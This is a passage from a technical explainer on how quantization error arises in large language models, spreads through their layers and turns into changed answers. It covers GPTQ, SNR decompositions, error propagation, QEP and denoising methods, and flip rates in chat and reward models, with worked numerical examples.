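The noise model still describes part of the process. GPTQ's output error is a sum with one term for each weight. Each term is the squared error from rounding the adjusted weight, multiplied by the part of its activation's energy that the remaining activations cannot predict. In the example, the other activation predicts 81% of the first one's energy, so the first weight's factor is 0.19. No weights remain to compensate for rounding the last weight, so its factor is 1. The total is 0.19 × 0.04² + 1 × 0.024² = 0.00088.

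These rounding errors come from ordinary rounding to nearest, so they should be roughly uniform, with variance Δ²/12. The average output error is then 1.19 × Δ²/12 for GPTQ and 2 × Δ²/12 for RTN. GPTQ should reduce the error by about 40% on average for activations like these, so the sevenfold reduction in the example is partly luck.

Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* that the worst case is Δ²/4 times the same sum. They do this by showing that GPTQ, run from the last weight to the first, is identical to a 1986 algorithm by Babai for finding a nearby point in a lattice. The bound fails if GPTQ's adjustments push a weight beyond the end of the grid and the quantizer clips it. They also designed versions of GPTQ that avoid clipping and were more accurate than the original.

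Because Σ includes the mean, GPTQ suppresses both the mean shift and the fluctuations. In Urban's network, GPTQ reached 80.7% without a separate bias correction.

### Size, signal and noise response

Zhou and colleagues separate the size of the weight error from its relation to the activations. They express the SNR of an output, in decibels, as

SNR = M + S − N,

where, with Σ̄ = Σ/tr(Σ),

- M = 10 log₁₀(‖w‖² / ‖e‖²) compares the size of the weights with the size of their errors.
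- S = 10 log₁₀(wᵀΣ̄w / ‖w‖²) measures how strongly the layer's activations excite the original weights.
- N = 10 log₁₀(eᵀΣ̄e / ‖e‖²) measures how strongly they excite the errors.

For the two weights above, the terms are:

| Method | M | S | N | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 21.6 dB | −1.0 dB | −0.2 dB | 20.9 dB |
| GPTQ | 19.5 dB | −1.0 dB | −10.7 dB | 29.3 dB |

GPTQ loses 2.1 dB in M and gains 10.5 dB from N. For errors in a random direction, eᵀΣ̄e averages ‖e‖²/d, where d is the number of inputs. This makes N −3 dB with two inputs and −36 dB with 4,096.

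Zhou and colleagues measured the three terms in ten models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, quantizing only the weights. They found these patterns:

| What changes | M | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit width, from 8 to 2 (GPTQ) | Falls steadily | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged |
| Method, at 3 bits | Changes | Unchanged | Changes |
| Task, at 3 bits (GPTQ) | Unchanged | Changes | Changes, highest for GSM8K |
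| Model size, from small to large (Qwen3, GPTQ at 3 bits) | Rises, then slips slightly | Tends to fall | Tends to fall |

N stays nearly constant across bit widths, which helps explain why GPTQ models followed the square law in the measurements by Helcig and colleagues. Adding bits shrinks the weight errors, but the output error they produce stays about the same relative to their size.

At 3 bits, RTN has a low M and a high N. GPTQ's main weakness is its low M. AWQ has a competitive M, but a larger N offsets part of the benefit. SpQR, the best of the four methods, stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision and has a high M and a low N. On Qwen3-8B, RTN kept 38% of the original model's above-chance performance, GPTQ and AWQ each kept 83%, and SpQR kept 91%.

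RTN's low M must come from its grid, because no method can have a smaller weight error on the same grid. Independent errors would also have a higher N than errors chosen to cancel, so RTN's high N does not necessarily mean that its errors align with the activations. Zhou and colleagues compare the methods only with one another, so they do not show whether RTN does worse than random errors would.

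The comparison of tasks used encyclopedia text (WikiText-2), everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). GSM8K had the lowest SNR, mainly because of its high N. The same quantized weights therefore produce noisier output on some inputs than on others, and no noise model based on the weights alone can predict this difference. But the mathematics inputs all began with the same five worked examples, so the result may partly reflect that prompt. The test also used GPTQ, so N may be high because GSM8K differs from GPTQ's sample text rather than because mathematics is unusually sensitive to weight errors.

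Larger models had a higher SNR overall, though not at every step up in size. None of M, S or N explains this trend alone. Larger models also amplify errors less from layer to layer.

### What the noise model predicts for a whole layer

Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, start from the noise model and derive a layer's SNR. They assume that the errors are uniform, average to zero, and are uncorrelated with the values and with one another, and that clipping is negligible. For b-bit weights, the formula, as a plain ratio instead of decibels, is

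SNR ≈ 12(2^b − 1)² · C · A.

The concentration, C, is the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of the squared ranges of the rows, so outliers make it smaller. The alignment is

A = E[‖Wx‖²] / (‖W‖² E[‖x‖²]),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It is large when the weights are large in the same directions as the activations. The formula for activation quantization has the same alignment term but uses the concentration of the activations. When both are quantized, their error energies add.

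For weights, this is equivalent to M + S − N for the whole layer, with N fixed at its value for independent errors. Comparing this formula with real layers therefore tests whether the errors are independent. Federici and colleagues made the comparison for Llama-3.2-1B and a rotated Qwen3-8B, at W4A4, W4A8 and W8A8, and found close agreement in almost all layers with an SNR between 5 and 50 dB. The W4A8 results are the most informative about weights, because 8-bit activations should add little error.

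The formula agrees with totals over all of a layer's outputs, but individual outputs can still be much better or worse than it predicts. Rare failures can also occur, as in the matrix in the 32-billion-parameter model where the errors of two input channels lined up.

### Improving the alignment

Rotation can raise the concentration by spreading out outliers, but it cannot change the alignment, A, because it preserves the lengths of Wx, W and x. Rescaling can change A. Suppose an output has weights of 0.1 and 1, and their activations are uncorrelated with RMS values of 10 and 1. The squared weights add up to 1.01 and the mean squared activations to 101. The output's mean square is 2, so A is 2/102, or about 0.02. Multiplying the smaller weight by 10 and dividing its activation by 10 leaves the output unchanged but makes both sums equal to 2. This raises A to 0.5, a gain of 14 dB, which is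 equivalent to more than two extra bits.

Federici and colleagues derive the transformation that maximises the alignment and find that it could add about 10 dB in large layers such as the down-projection. The full transformation takes too much computation at run time, so they apply it in blocks of 128 channels and follow it with a Hadamard rotation. With 4-bit RTN weights and 4-bit activations, Llama-3-8B then averaged 67.8% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 60.6% for QuaRot's rotation and 73.4% for the original model. With GPTQ weights, the advantage over QuaRot shrank to about one point (68.3% compared with 67.2%), probably because GPTQ already accounts for the activations when it quantizes the weights, which leaves less for the transformation to improve.

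On a floating-point grid, weight errors can be related to the activations even with plain RTN, because larger weights have larger errors. In the example, before rescaling, the large weight multiplies the small activation. If each error is proportional to its weight, most of the error falls on the large weight, where the small activation limits its effect on the output. The squared output error is about 25 times smaller than if the same error energy were spread evenly over both weights. A rotation mixes the two channels and can remove this advantage. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) gives this as a reason rotation can do harm on an ideal floating-point grid. In real formats, the block scale also matters, and MXFP4's power-of-two scale still favours rotation within each block.

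## What happens to the error as it passes through the layers?

In a quantized model, every layer after the first receives inputs that already contain errors. Errors from early layers stay in the residual stream and affect everything later layers compute from it.

*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) treats the error in the stream as the sum of the errors that the layers have added, and its variance as the sum of their variances. Adding variances is correct only if the errors are uncorrelated. As within a layer, errors that all point the same way build up much faster. Thirty-two errors of length 1 would add up to a length of 32, compared with about 5.7 if they were uncorrelated. Part of the error that a layer adds is its response to errors in its input, and that part depends on what earlier layers did.

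### Inherited error and new error

Zhou and colleagues separate the two parts by running each transformer block (an attention part and a feed-forward part) under two extra conditions. Running the original block on the quantized model's input gives the inherited error, and running the quantized block on the original model's input gives the new error. They describe the build-up as

R_{l+1} ≈ G_l R_l + Q_l.

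Here R_l is the energy of the error entering block l divided by the energy of the original activations there. Q_l is the energy of the new error divided by the energy of the block's original output. The gain, G_l, is the factor by which the original block changes the relative energy of the error it receives.

Suppose the first block's input is exact and every block adds a new error of 0.01. With a gain of 1.1, the error after the second block is 1.1 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.021. The table continues the calculation for three gains.

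| Blocks passed | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| 30 | 0.096 | 0.300 | 1.645 |

The error levels off if the gain is below one (in this case at 0.1), grows in proportion to depth if the gain is exactly one, and grows exponentially if the gain is above one. In the exponential case, the error has more energy than the signal after 30 blocks. The gain also determines which blocks matter most. By the end of the model, the first block's error is 16 times its original size with a gain of 1.1, but a twentieth of its original size with a gain of 0.9.

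All these quantities are relative to the signal, so a block can have a gain below one without removing any error. If a block leaves the error unchanged while its output increases the energy of the stream by 25%, the gain is 0.8.

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. Inherited error made up most of the total in the early, middle and late thirds of every model, and new error was noticeable mainly in the early layers. The two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) amplified the error through many consecutive middle layers. In the larger models, the gain mostly stayed near or slightly below one, apart from isolated peaks.

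### Do the energies really add?

The recurrence adds the energies of the two errors, which requires two things. The errors themselves must add up, and they must be uncorrelated.

The first condition would fail if a quantized block responded to an incorrect input differently from the original block. Zhou and colleagues call this difference the interaction, and found that its energy was small in most layers. A small interaction is necessary for treating the inherited and new errors as separate noise sources, but it does not show that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the inherited error has an energy of 0.04 and the new error 0.01. With no interaction, the total is 0.05 if they are uncorrelated, 0.09 if they point in the same direction, and 0.01 if they point in opposite directions.

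Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence by rebuilding the total error without the exact equation's term for the interaction and all the correlations. They started from zero error and applied the recurrence block by block, using the measured gains and new errors. The result closely matched the actual error, with an R² of 0.98 on HellaSwag and 0.92 on GSM8K. If new errors had consistently pointed the same way as inherited ones, the rebuilt totals would have fallen further and further below the actual error.

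New and inherited errors therefore seem to be roughly uncorrelated in these models, as assumed in the noise model. The match was worse in some layers, particularly for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The R² values are for logarithms, so they can be high despite large misses when the errors span a wide range. The gains were calculated from the real errors, so the test does not show whether the blocks would amplify random noise by the same amount.

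### Does the error have to grow?

Arai and Ichikawa (2025), in *Quantization Error Propagation*, quantized only the first 10 blocks of Llama-2-7B with RTN. The squared error kept growing in the later blocks, even though those blocks were kept at full precision. But they measured absolute error. The residual stream usually grows with depth too, so the absolute error can grow while the relative error stays the same or falls.

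They describe the growth as exponential and try to prove that it must be under certain conditions, but the proof fails because one step treats a lower limit on how much a layer can stretch its input as an upper limit. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case bound, in which each later block m multiplies an error by up to 1 + K_m, where K_m is the most the block's own output can change per unit change in its input. If every K_m is 0.1, an error from the first of 30 blocks can grow to 16 times its length. Random errors rarely point in the direction that a block stretches most, let alone in every block, so the bound is not a good estimate of typical growth.

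### How well error size predicts performance

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of its above-chance performance each Qwen3 model kept after GPTQ quantization, averaged over tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning:

| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
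| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

To test whether the SNR of the internal activations predicts these differences, they compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect and checked whether the setting with the higher SNR also kept more performance. They left out pairs whose performance differed by less than one percentage point. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Across bit widths, the SNR ordered 98.3% of the pairs correctly. This test is easy because removing bits nearly always increases the error and lowers performance. In a harder test, across quantization methods at the same bit width, the SNR ordered 87–89% of the pairs correctly.

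Across model sizes, the result depended on how they calculated the SNR. They got 88–89% of pairs right using the SNR of a typical channel, but only 47.7%, no better than guessing, when they divided the total energy of all activations by the total energy of all errors. A few channels with very large activations can account for most of such a total, as in the earlier example where one outlier hid the loss of seven other values. The overall size of the error is therefore a good guide to damage within one model, but not for comparing different models.

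*RDQ* (2026) reports an even closer relationship. It uses KL divergence to measure how far the distribution of values in the residual stream has moved at each layer, then adds up the results. Across methods and bit widths, this sum had a correlation of 0.999 with the logarithm of perplexity. However, both quantities rise as quantization gets coarser, and a few badly damaged models can produce a very high correlation almost by themselves. The correlation therefore does not show that the sum can predict small differences between good quantizers.

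### Why the same inputs suffer

*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much quantization raised the loss on each of 10,000 web documents, instead of averaging across them. It covered four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and several 3-bit and 4-bit methods, including GPTQ, AWQ and NormalFloat, the family of formats that includes NF4.

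Different methods damaged the same documents. Over 50 pairs of methods, the correlation between their increases in loss averaged 0.82, though it was 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. The average overlap between the 10% of documents that each method damaged most corresponds to two methods sharing about two thirds of them, compared with a tenth by chance.

The smaller a document's residual stream in the original model's last layer, the more 3-bit quantization raised the loss on that document, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 in the four models. This is surprising because large activations amplify weight errors.

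Chang and colleagues trace the reversal to RMSNorm. Before each layer, RMSNorm divides each vector in the stream by its RMS value and then multiplies each channel by a learned weight. In the upper layers, these weights are usually very small for the channels with the largest outliers.

For example, suppose that one token has the values 20, 1, 1 and 1, another has 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the learned weights are 0.1 for the first channel and 1 for the others. The first vector has a length of 20.1 and the second 4.4. Dividing each vector by its RMS value shrinks the three ordinary values to 0.10 in the first and 0.46 in the second. The learned weight then cuts the outlier to a tenth of its size in both, which leaves the first vector with a length of 0.26 and the second with 0.82. The layer therefore receives a larger input from the token whose residual stream was smaller.

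### Would random noise hit the same documents?

The agreement between methods is compatible with the noise model, because independent errors can still do similar damage to the same inputs. With independent weight errors, the average squared output error is proportional to the squared length of the input, so in the example it would be almost ten times as large for the second token as for the first. The same holds for the whole model. The Hessian of the loss differs from one document to another, and almost any noise would increase the loss more on a document whose Hessian has a large trace.

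This could be tested by adding two independent draws of matched noise to the same model and correlating the damage they do on each document. If the correlation were also about 0.8, the agreement between quantizers would reflect only which documents are fragile. If it were much lower, the quantizers' errors would have to share some structure. Chang and colleagues did not run this control, so their findings are compatible with the noise model, and their explanation of the reversal works equally well for random errors.

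They also found that most of the damage came from error carried over from earlier layers rather than from quantizing the weights of the later layers. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, 3-bit AWQ raised perplexity on the worst documents from 5.60 to 8.67. Restoring the weights of the top seven layers to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05.

Correcting activations in the upper half of the model helped much more. Each feed-forward part multiplies the outputs of two matrices, "gate" and "up", and passes the product through a third. Chang and colleagues replaced one kind of output at a time with the original model's values. The table gives the perplexity on the worst documents with 3-bit AWQ.

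| Replaced with original values | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-12B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.26 | 10.68 | 8.67 | 5.25 |
| Attention output | 11.12 | 9.27 | 7.61 | 4.73 |
| Up output | 12.64 | 9.97 | 12.49 | 3.24 |
| Gate output | 10.20 | 6.42 | 6.13 | 2.94 |
| Whole feed-forward output | 9.73 | 5.95 | 6.05 | 2.73 |
| Original model | 9.42 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 2.66 |

The gate's errors mostly came from its input. In Llama-3-8B quantized to 3-bit NormalFloat, correcting the gate's input lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53, while restoring the gate's weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45.

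The "up" results are harder to reconcile with independent noise. If the errors in the gate and up outputs were independent, removing one should not do harm on average, yet doing so in Mistral raised perplexity from 8.67 to 12.49. The two errors must partly compensate for each other in that model, which is plausible because both matrices receive the same incorrect input. Errors can thus be roughly uncorrelated from block to block and still depend on each other within a block.

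Quantization raised the loss most on documents that the original model predicted well, since poor predictions have less room to get worse. For Llama-3-70B with 3-bit AWQ, the loss rose by an average of 0.67 on the documents the original model predicted best, but by only 0.14 on those it predicted very poorly.

### When the signal disappears

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind the recurrence, argues that quantized models fail in two ways. In signal degradation, the model still computes normally, but accumulated noise makes the results less precise. In computation collapse, important components stop working and the information disappears in the early layers.

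The main experiments used GPTQ on Llama-3.1-8B and asked for simple facts, such as a country's capital. The 4-bit model got 2,116 of the 7,777 facts wrong that the original model knew. Even in these cases, the correct answer usually stayed among the model's top few candidates. In the 2-bit model, it fell to a rank in the thousands. Further measurements on the same 2,116 facts also differed sharply:

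| Measure | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of feed-forward output to the original | about 0.8 | near 0 |
| Overlap of main activation directions with the original's | above 0.8 | near 0 |
| Overlap of main error directions with the original's activation directions | about 0.3 | about 0.8 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the last row that the 4-bit error resembles random noise and the 2-bit error does not. But the measure compares 50 directions with 50 others in 4,096 dimensions, where random directions would overlap by only about 0.01, so the 4-bit error is far from random by this measure. It may have started out random and become aligned as it passed through the layers, but confirming this would require a test with injected noise.

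At 2 bits, the error overlaps heavily with the signal because it contains the lost signal with its sign reversed, as it does when activations round to zero. The overlap occurs whether rounding or very strong random noise destroyed the signal.

In the 2-bit model, more than 30% of the gate's inputs had the wrong sign, which can switch a neuron on when it should be off. If the values are normally distributed, independent noise needs 1.9 times the signal's energy to reverse 30% of the signs. Noise with 4% of the signal's energy would reverse about 6%.

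The sudden drop in accuracy at 2 bits is not clear evidence of a new mechanism either. In the results above, Qwen3-14B lost 1.9% of its performance at 4 bits, 12.1% at 3 and 91.6% at 2, so the loss grew by factors of 6.4 and 7.6. On an offset grid, the square of the step size grows by factors of 4.6 and 5.4. The loss therefore grows somewhat faster than the square law predicts, but it does so from 4 to 3 bits as well as from 3 to 2.

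At 2 bits, the assumption that errors are small no longer holds. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B that kept all later layers at full precision, quantizing only the first layer to 2 bits reduced accuracy to 65% on facts that the 4-bit model had answered correctly. Quantizing the first two layers reduced it to 42%, and quantizing the first four reduced it to 11%. Once the error is as large as the signal, a block's response is no longer proportional to the size of the error, so the block has no fixed gain and the second-order formula for the loss no longer applies. Plain rounding at 2 bits also produces errors that are correlated with the weights, which violates the noise model. The experiments did not include random noise of the same size, so they do not show whether the accuracy loss comes from the size of the errors or from their correlation with the weights.

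Zhou and colleagues note that the two kinds of failure are not tied to particular bit widths. Results from Arai and Ichikawa support this. At 2 bits, Llama-2-70B had a perplexity of 107 with GPTQ but only 6.5 with QuIP, which rotates the weights before rounding them.

The two kinds of failure also responded differently to repair. For the 4-bit models, Zhou and colleagues kept the most sensitive weights or layers at higher precision and amplified the output of the model's most confident layer. This recovered 64–81% of the facts that four models had lost. Some of that recovery would happen with any change to the weights, because the test included only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong. Similar repairs did not rescue the 2-bit models.

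### Making new errors cancel old ones

If new errors are uncorrelated with inherited ones, a quantizer can do better by choosing new errors that offset them. This extends GPTQ's idea from the weights of one layer to the whole model. Standard GPTQ can use the quantized model's activations as sample data, but it tries to reproduce what the original weights would produce from those incorrect inputs. The method of Arai and Ichikawa, QEP, aims for what the original model would have produced from the correct ones:

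minimise ‖WX − ŴX̂‖²,

where X holds the original activations, X̂ the quantized model's activations, and Ŵ the quantized weights. Before rounding, the best weights are

W* = W + W(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

QEP adds only part of this correction, usually half, to avoid fitting the sample data too closely. It then rounds the corrected weights with RTN, GPTQ or another method.

How much of the inherited error a correction can remove depends on the error's structure. For example, a single weight of 1 might receive an input with a variance of 1 and an inherited error with a variance of 0.25. If the error is independent noise, the best correction reduces the weight to 0.8, which lowers the squared output error only from 0.25 to 0.20. If the error comes from halving the input, it also has a variance of 0.25, but doubling the weight removes it completely. With many inputs, a correction can remove more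 of the noise because related activations help estimate the correct values.

The table gives the WikiText-2 perplexity of Llama-2-7B with one scale per row of weights.

| Bits | Method | Without QEP | With QEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | RTN | 6.12 | 6.02 |
| 4 | GPTQ | 6.08 | 5.93 |
| 3 | RTN | 539.87 | 17.31 |
| 3 | GPTQ | 10.88 | 7.90 |
| 2 | RTN | 17,784 | 97,153 |
| 2 | QuIP | 65.59 | 11.97 |

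The correction helps most when the errors are large but the model still works. It cannot make 2-bit RTN work, because little of the signal remains. Arai and Ichikawa also give a proof that QEP never increases the output error, but the proof ignores products of errors, which are no longer small at 2 bits.

### Treating inherited error as Gaussian noise

QEP has to quantize the layers in order, because each correction depends on the errors of the layers before it. Scholten, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Denoising*, avoid this by replacing the inherited error with artificial noise, so that all layers can be quantized in parallel. They run the original model once normally and once with independent Gaussian noise added to the input of every weight matrix. The noise in each channel is proportional to the channel's largest value, and it passes through the later layers as real error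 would. They then choose quantized weights that minimise

E‖Ŵ(x + λη) − W(x + ρη)‖² + α‖Ŵ − W‖²,

where x is the correct input and η is the noise that reaches the layer. The settings λ and ρ determine how much noise the quantized layer's input and its target contain. When ρ is smaller than λ, the layer has to remove some of the noise. The last term keeps the weights close to the originals. With real inherited error instead of noise, λ = 1 and no last term, the formula becomes QEP's objective, and 1 − ρ is the strength of the correction.

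The objective depends on the noise only through averages of products, such as E[ηηᵀ] and E[xηᵀ]. Two kinds of noise with the same values of these averages would give the same weights, so the Gaussian shape matters only by affecting how the noise passes through the layers.

Scholten and colleagues tested the method with 3-bit GPTQ and random rotations on four Llama models. The table gives perplexity averaged over three text collections. "Measured error" comes from a copy of the model already quantized in parallel.

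| Treatment of inherited error | 1B | 3B | 8B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 17.07 | 12.11 | 9.94 | 6.40 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.51 | 11.97 | 9.81 | 6.37 |
| Gaussian noise and measured error | 16.30 | 11.88 | 9.78 | 6.33 |
| Corrected layer by layer | 15.29 | 11.41 | 9.51 | 6.21 |
| Original model | 11.33 | 9.17 | 7.57 | 5.73 |

Noise alone achieved 18–31% of the improvement from correcting the error layer by layer. Adding the measured error, which can be correlated with the signal, raised this to 34–43%. Part of the inherited error therefore seems to depend on the signal, which independent noise does not reproduce. But in the 1B model, the measured error alone achieved 30%, no more than noise alone. Noise may help partly by shrinking the weights, which makes a layer less sensitive to any error in its input.

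The effect of the noise also depends on whether it passes through later layers. In the 1B model, noise achieved 28% of the improvement when it did, and 11% when it affected only the layer receiving it.

At 2 bits with the vector quantizer QuIP#, noise achieved 38% of the improvement in the 1B model and 86% in the 3B model. It did better than the layer-by-layer correction in the two larger models, but that correction did little for QuIP# there, so it was easier to outperform. Noise was also less reliable after learned rotations, where it slightly raised the 8B model's perplexity at 3 bits.

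At 3 bits, correcting the real error in the first quarter of the blocks achieved 40–60% of the improvement from correcting every block. Early errors pass through more blocks, so correcting them also removes their effects on later blocks. Scholten and colleagues point out that later layers may also contribute less to the output, and their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

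## How does the error turn into changed answers?

A quantized model can answer many questions differently from the original model and still get about the same number right, because some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six quantization settings on Llama-2 and Yi chat models across seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

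The 13.6% comes from an 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. About 8.0% of the answers went from right to wrong and 5.6% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 2.4 points. With a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-2-13B, 6.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 0.14 points. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the two flip rates to 20.9% and 10.0%.

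In the conference version of the paper, Dutta and colleagues produced the same pattern without quantization by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Standard deviation of noise | Accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | None | 49.39% | – |
| GSM8K | 0.0001 | 48.97% | 8.23% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | None | 53.24% | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0005 | 53.49% | 6.05% |

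Answers can therefore flip while accuracy stays steady without any special property of rounding error. But the noise was not the same size as any quantizer's error, so the experiment does not test whether noise and rounding cause equally many flips. GSM8K had more flips even with a fifth of the noise, probably because a model writes out many steps before its final number, and a change in any step can alter the result.

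### Why the flips nearly cancel

Answers don't go from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right, even though most models start with more right answers than wrong ones and a changed wrong answer can still be wrong. This is because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, which makes them easier to change. Dutta and colleagues measured the margin as the difference in probability between the model's two most probable options. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, it averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

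Out of 1,000 questions, this model gets 632 right and 368 wrong at 16 bits. Quantizing it to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library changes 32 of the right answers (5.0%) and 49 of the wrong ones (13.2%). About half of those 49 become right, more than the one third expected by chance, because the correct option is often the model's second choice. The model loses 32 right answers and gains 24, so accuracy falls by only 0.8 points even though 56 answers flip between right and wrong.

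To test whether such flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' conversations out of 10. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six quantized versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. However, the 8-bit GPTQ version lost 0.21 points even though only 0.26% of its MMLU answers had flipped, and one quantized version of Llama-2-13B gained 0.35. Differences of this size may come from the grading.

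The paper also argues that perplexity hides changes in the same way. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B raised the KL divergence to 0.20 but left perplexity at 5.70. A real model is unlikely to behave this way. If the original probabilities are well calibrated, the average loss rises by exactly the KL divergence, which would raise perplexity from 5.70 to about 7.0. Perplexity probably stayed the same because the calculation did not rescale the noisy probabilities to add up to 1.

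### A formula for the chance of a flip

Suppose a model chooses between two options whose scores differ by m. Quantization changes this difference by ε, and the noise model treats ε as normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the value of m. The choice flips if ε has the opposite sign to m and is larger in size, so

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if two responses score 3.2 and 2.6 and σ is 1.2, the margin is half of σ and the chance of a flip is 31%. If the second response scores 0.8 instead, the margin is 2σ and the chance falls to 2.3%. At 3σ it is 0.13%.

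The formula also explains why accuracy can stay flat. Give each decision a positive margin if it is right and a negative one if it is wrong, and let f(m) be the density of these margins. Only decisions near zero are likely to flip. If the density is continuous there, almost as many of them are wrong as right, so the flips in the two directions nearly cancel. For small σ, adding up the probabilities gives

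share of decisions that flip ≈ 2f(0)σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.8 f(0)σ,

loss of accuracy ≈ ½f′(0)σ².

The number of flips depends on how many decisions lie near zero, while the loss of accuracy depends only on how much faster the right ones accumulate than the wrong ones as one moves away from zero. With f(0) = 0.05 and a slope f′(0) of 0.01, the results are:

| σ | Decisions that flip | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
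| 1 | 4.0% | 0.50 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.13 points |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 0.03 points |

Halving the error halves the number of flips but cuts the loss of accuracy to a quarter. The drop to a quarter agrees with the earlier approximation that the relative loss of accuracy is proportional to the variance of the error.

The GPTQ results of Dutta and colleagues can be used to check the first part. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the quantization step 17 or 18 times as large, depending on the grid. In the three Llama-2 models, flips on MMLU increased by factors of 14, 15 and 16, with the largest model going from 0.26% to 4.26%. If flips grew with the square of the step size, they would have increased about 300-fold. In the two Yi models, the factor was only 6.7. These models already had more than 1% flips at 8 bits, perhaps because some of their top options were almost exactly tied, so a tiny change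 could reverse them.

### A test on reward models

Reward models suit this formula because they give each response a single score, and the decision depends only on which of two scores is higher. Developers use these models to train language models and to pick the best of several responses. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, using up to four 4-bit methods on each. They compared the models' decisions before and after quantization on the 2,985 response pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. The table shows some of the results.

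| Model | Quantizer | Change in accuracy | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | RTN | −4.96 points | 12.33% | 258 | 110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | NF4 | −0.03 points | 3.99% | 60 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | −4.22 points | 9.18% | 200 | 74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RTN | −0.34 points | 3.02% | 50 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | NF4 | −0.20 points | 1.21% | 21 | 15 |

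Accuracy usually showed that quantization had changed the Llama models' decisions, but not how many had changed. In 19 of the 24 settings for these models, significantly more decisions went from right to wrong than the reverse, although the result is weak for one model's four settings. Shewale and colleagues conclude that accuracy barely reflects changed decisions. That is true in the most extreme case, where NF4 changed 119 of the 1-billion-parameter model's decisions but accuracy differed by only one pair.

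To test the formula, the researchers measured σ as the standard deviation of the change in margin, rather than fitting it to the flips. In each of 30 settings, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had original margins below 2σ. The median was 97%, close to the 98% that the noise model predicts if margins are spread evenly, so the formula is a good description of where flips happen.

It is less accurate about the number of flips. It predicted too many in all 30 settings, even when the researchers measured σ on half of the pairs and counted flips in the other half. For Llama-3.2-1B with NF4, it predicted that 7.3% of the pairs in the second half would flip, but only 3.8% did.

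Shewale and colleagues do not explain this gap. Heavy tails in the noise can explain only some of it, because a few very large changes raise σ without causing many flips. A Laplace distribution, whose tails are about as heavy as those in several of these models, would produce only 11% fewer flips than a normal distribution with the same σ. The excess is mostly in flips from right to wrong. The formula predicted 1.1 to 2.4 times too many of these, but came within 20% for flips from wrong to right in 19 of the 30 settings. This suggests that right decisions are more stable than their margins imply, so the noise is not fully independent of whether the model was right.

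The formula erred in the other direction, predicting too few flips, in two of six settings with generative judges, which are chat models asked to name the better of two responses. The shortfall was slight in one setting, but for Qwen2.5-3B with RTN, the formula predicted 23.6% flips and 37.6% occurred. Many of these flips had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where normally distributed noise would almost never reverse a decision. A systematic shift could, because σ measures only how much the changes vary around their mean.

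Quantization flips fewer answers in larger models because fewer of their decisions are close. With NF4, 24.9% of the comparisons had margins below 2σ in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only 7.0% did in the 8-billion-parameter model. The comparisons included RewardBench and extra mathematics problems.

However, a smaller error in the layers' outputs does not guarantee fewer changed decisions. In Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ's output error was about a third of RTN's in the layers tested, yet GPTQ changed 9.18% of the decisions, compared with 7.04% for RTN.

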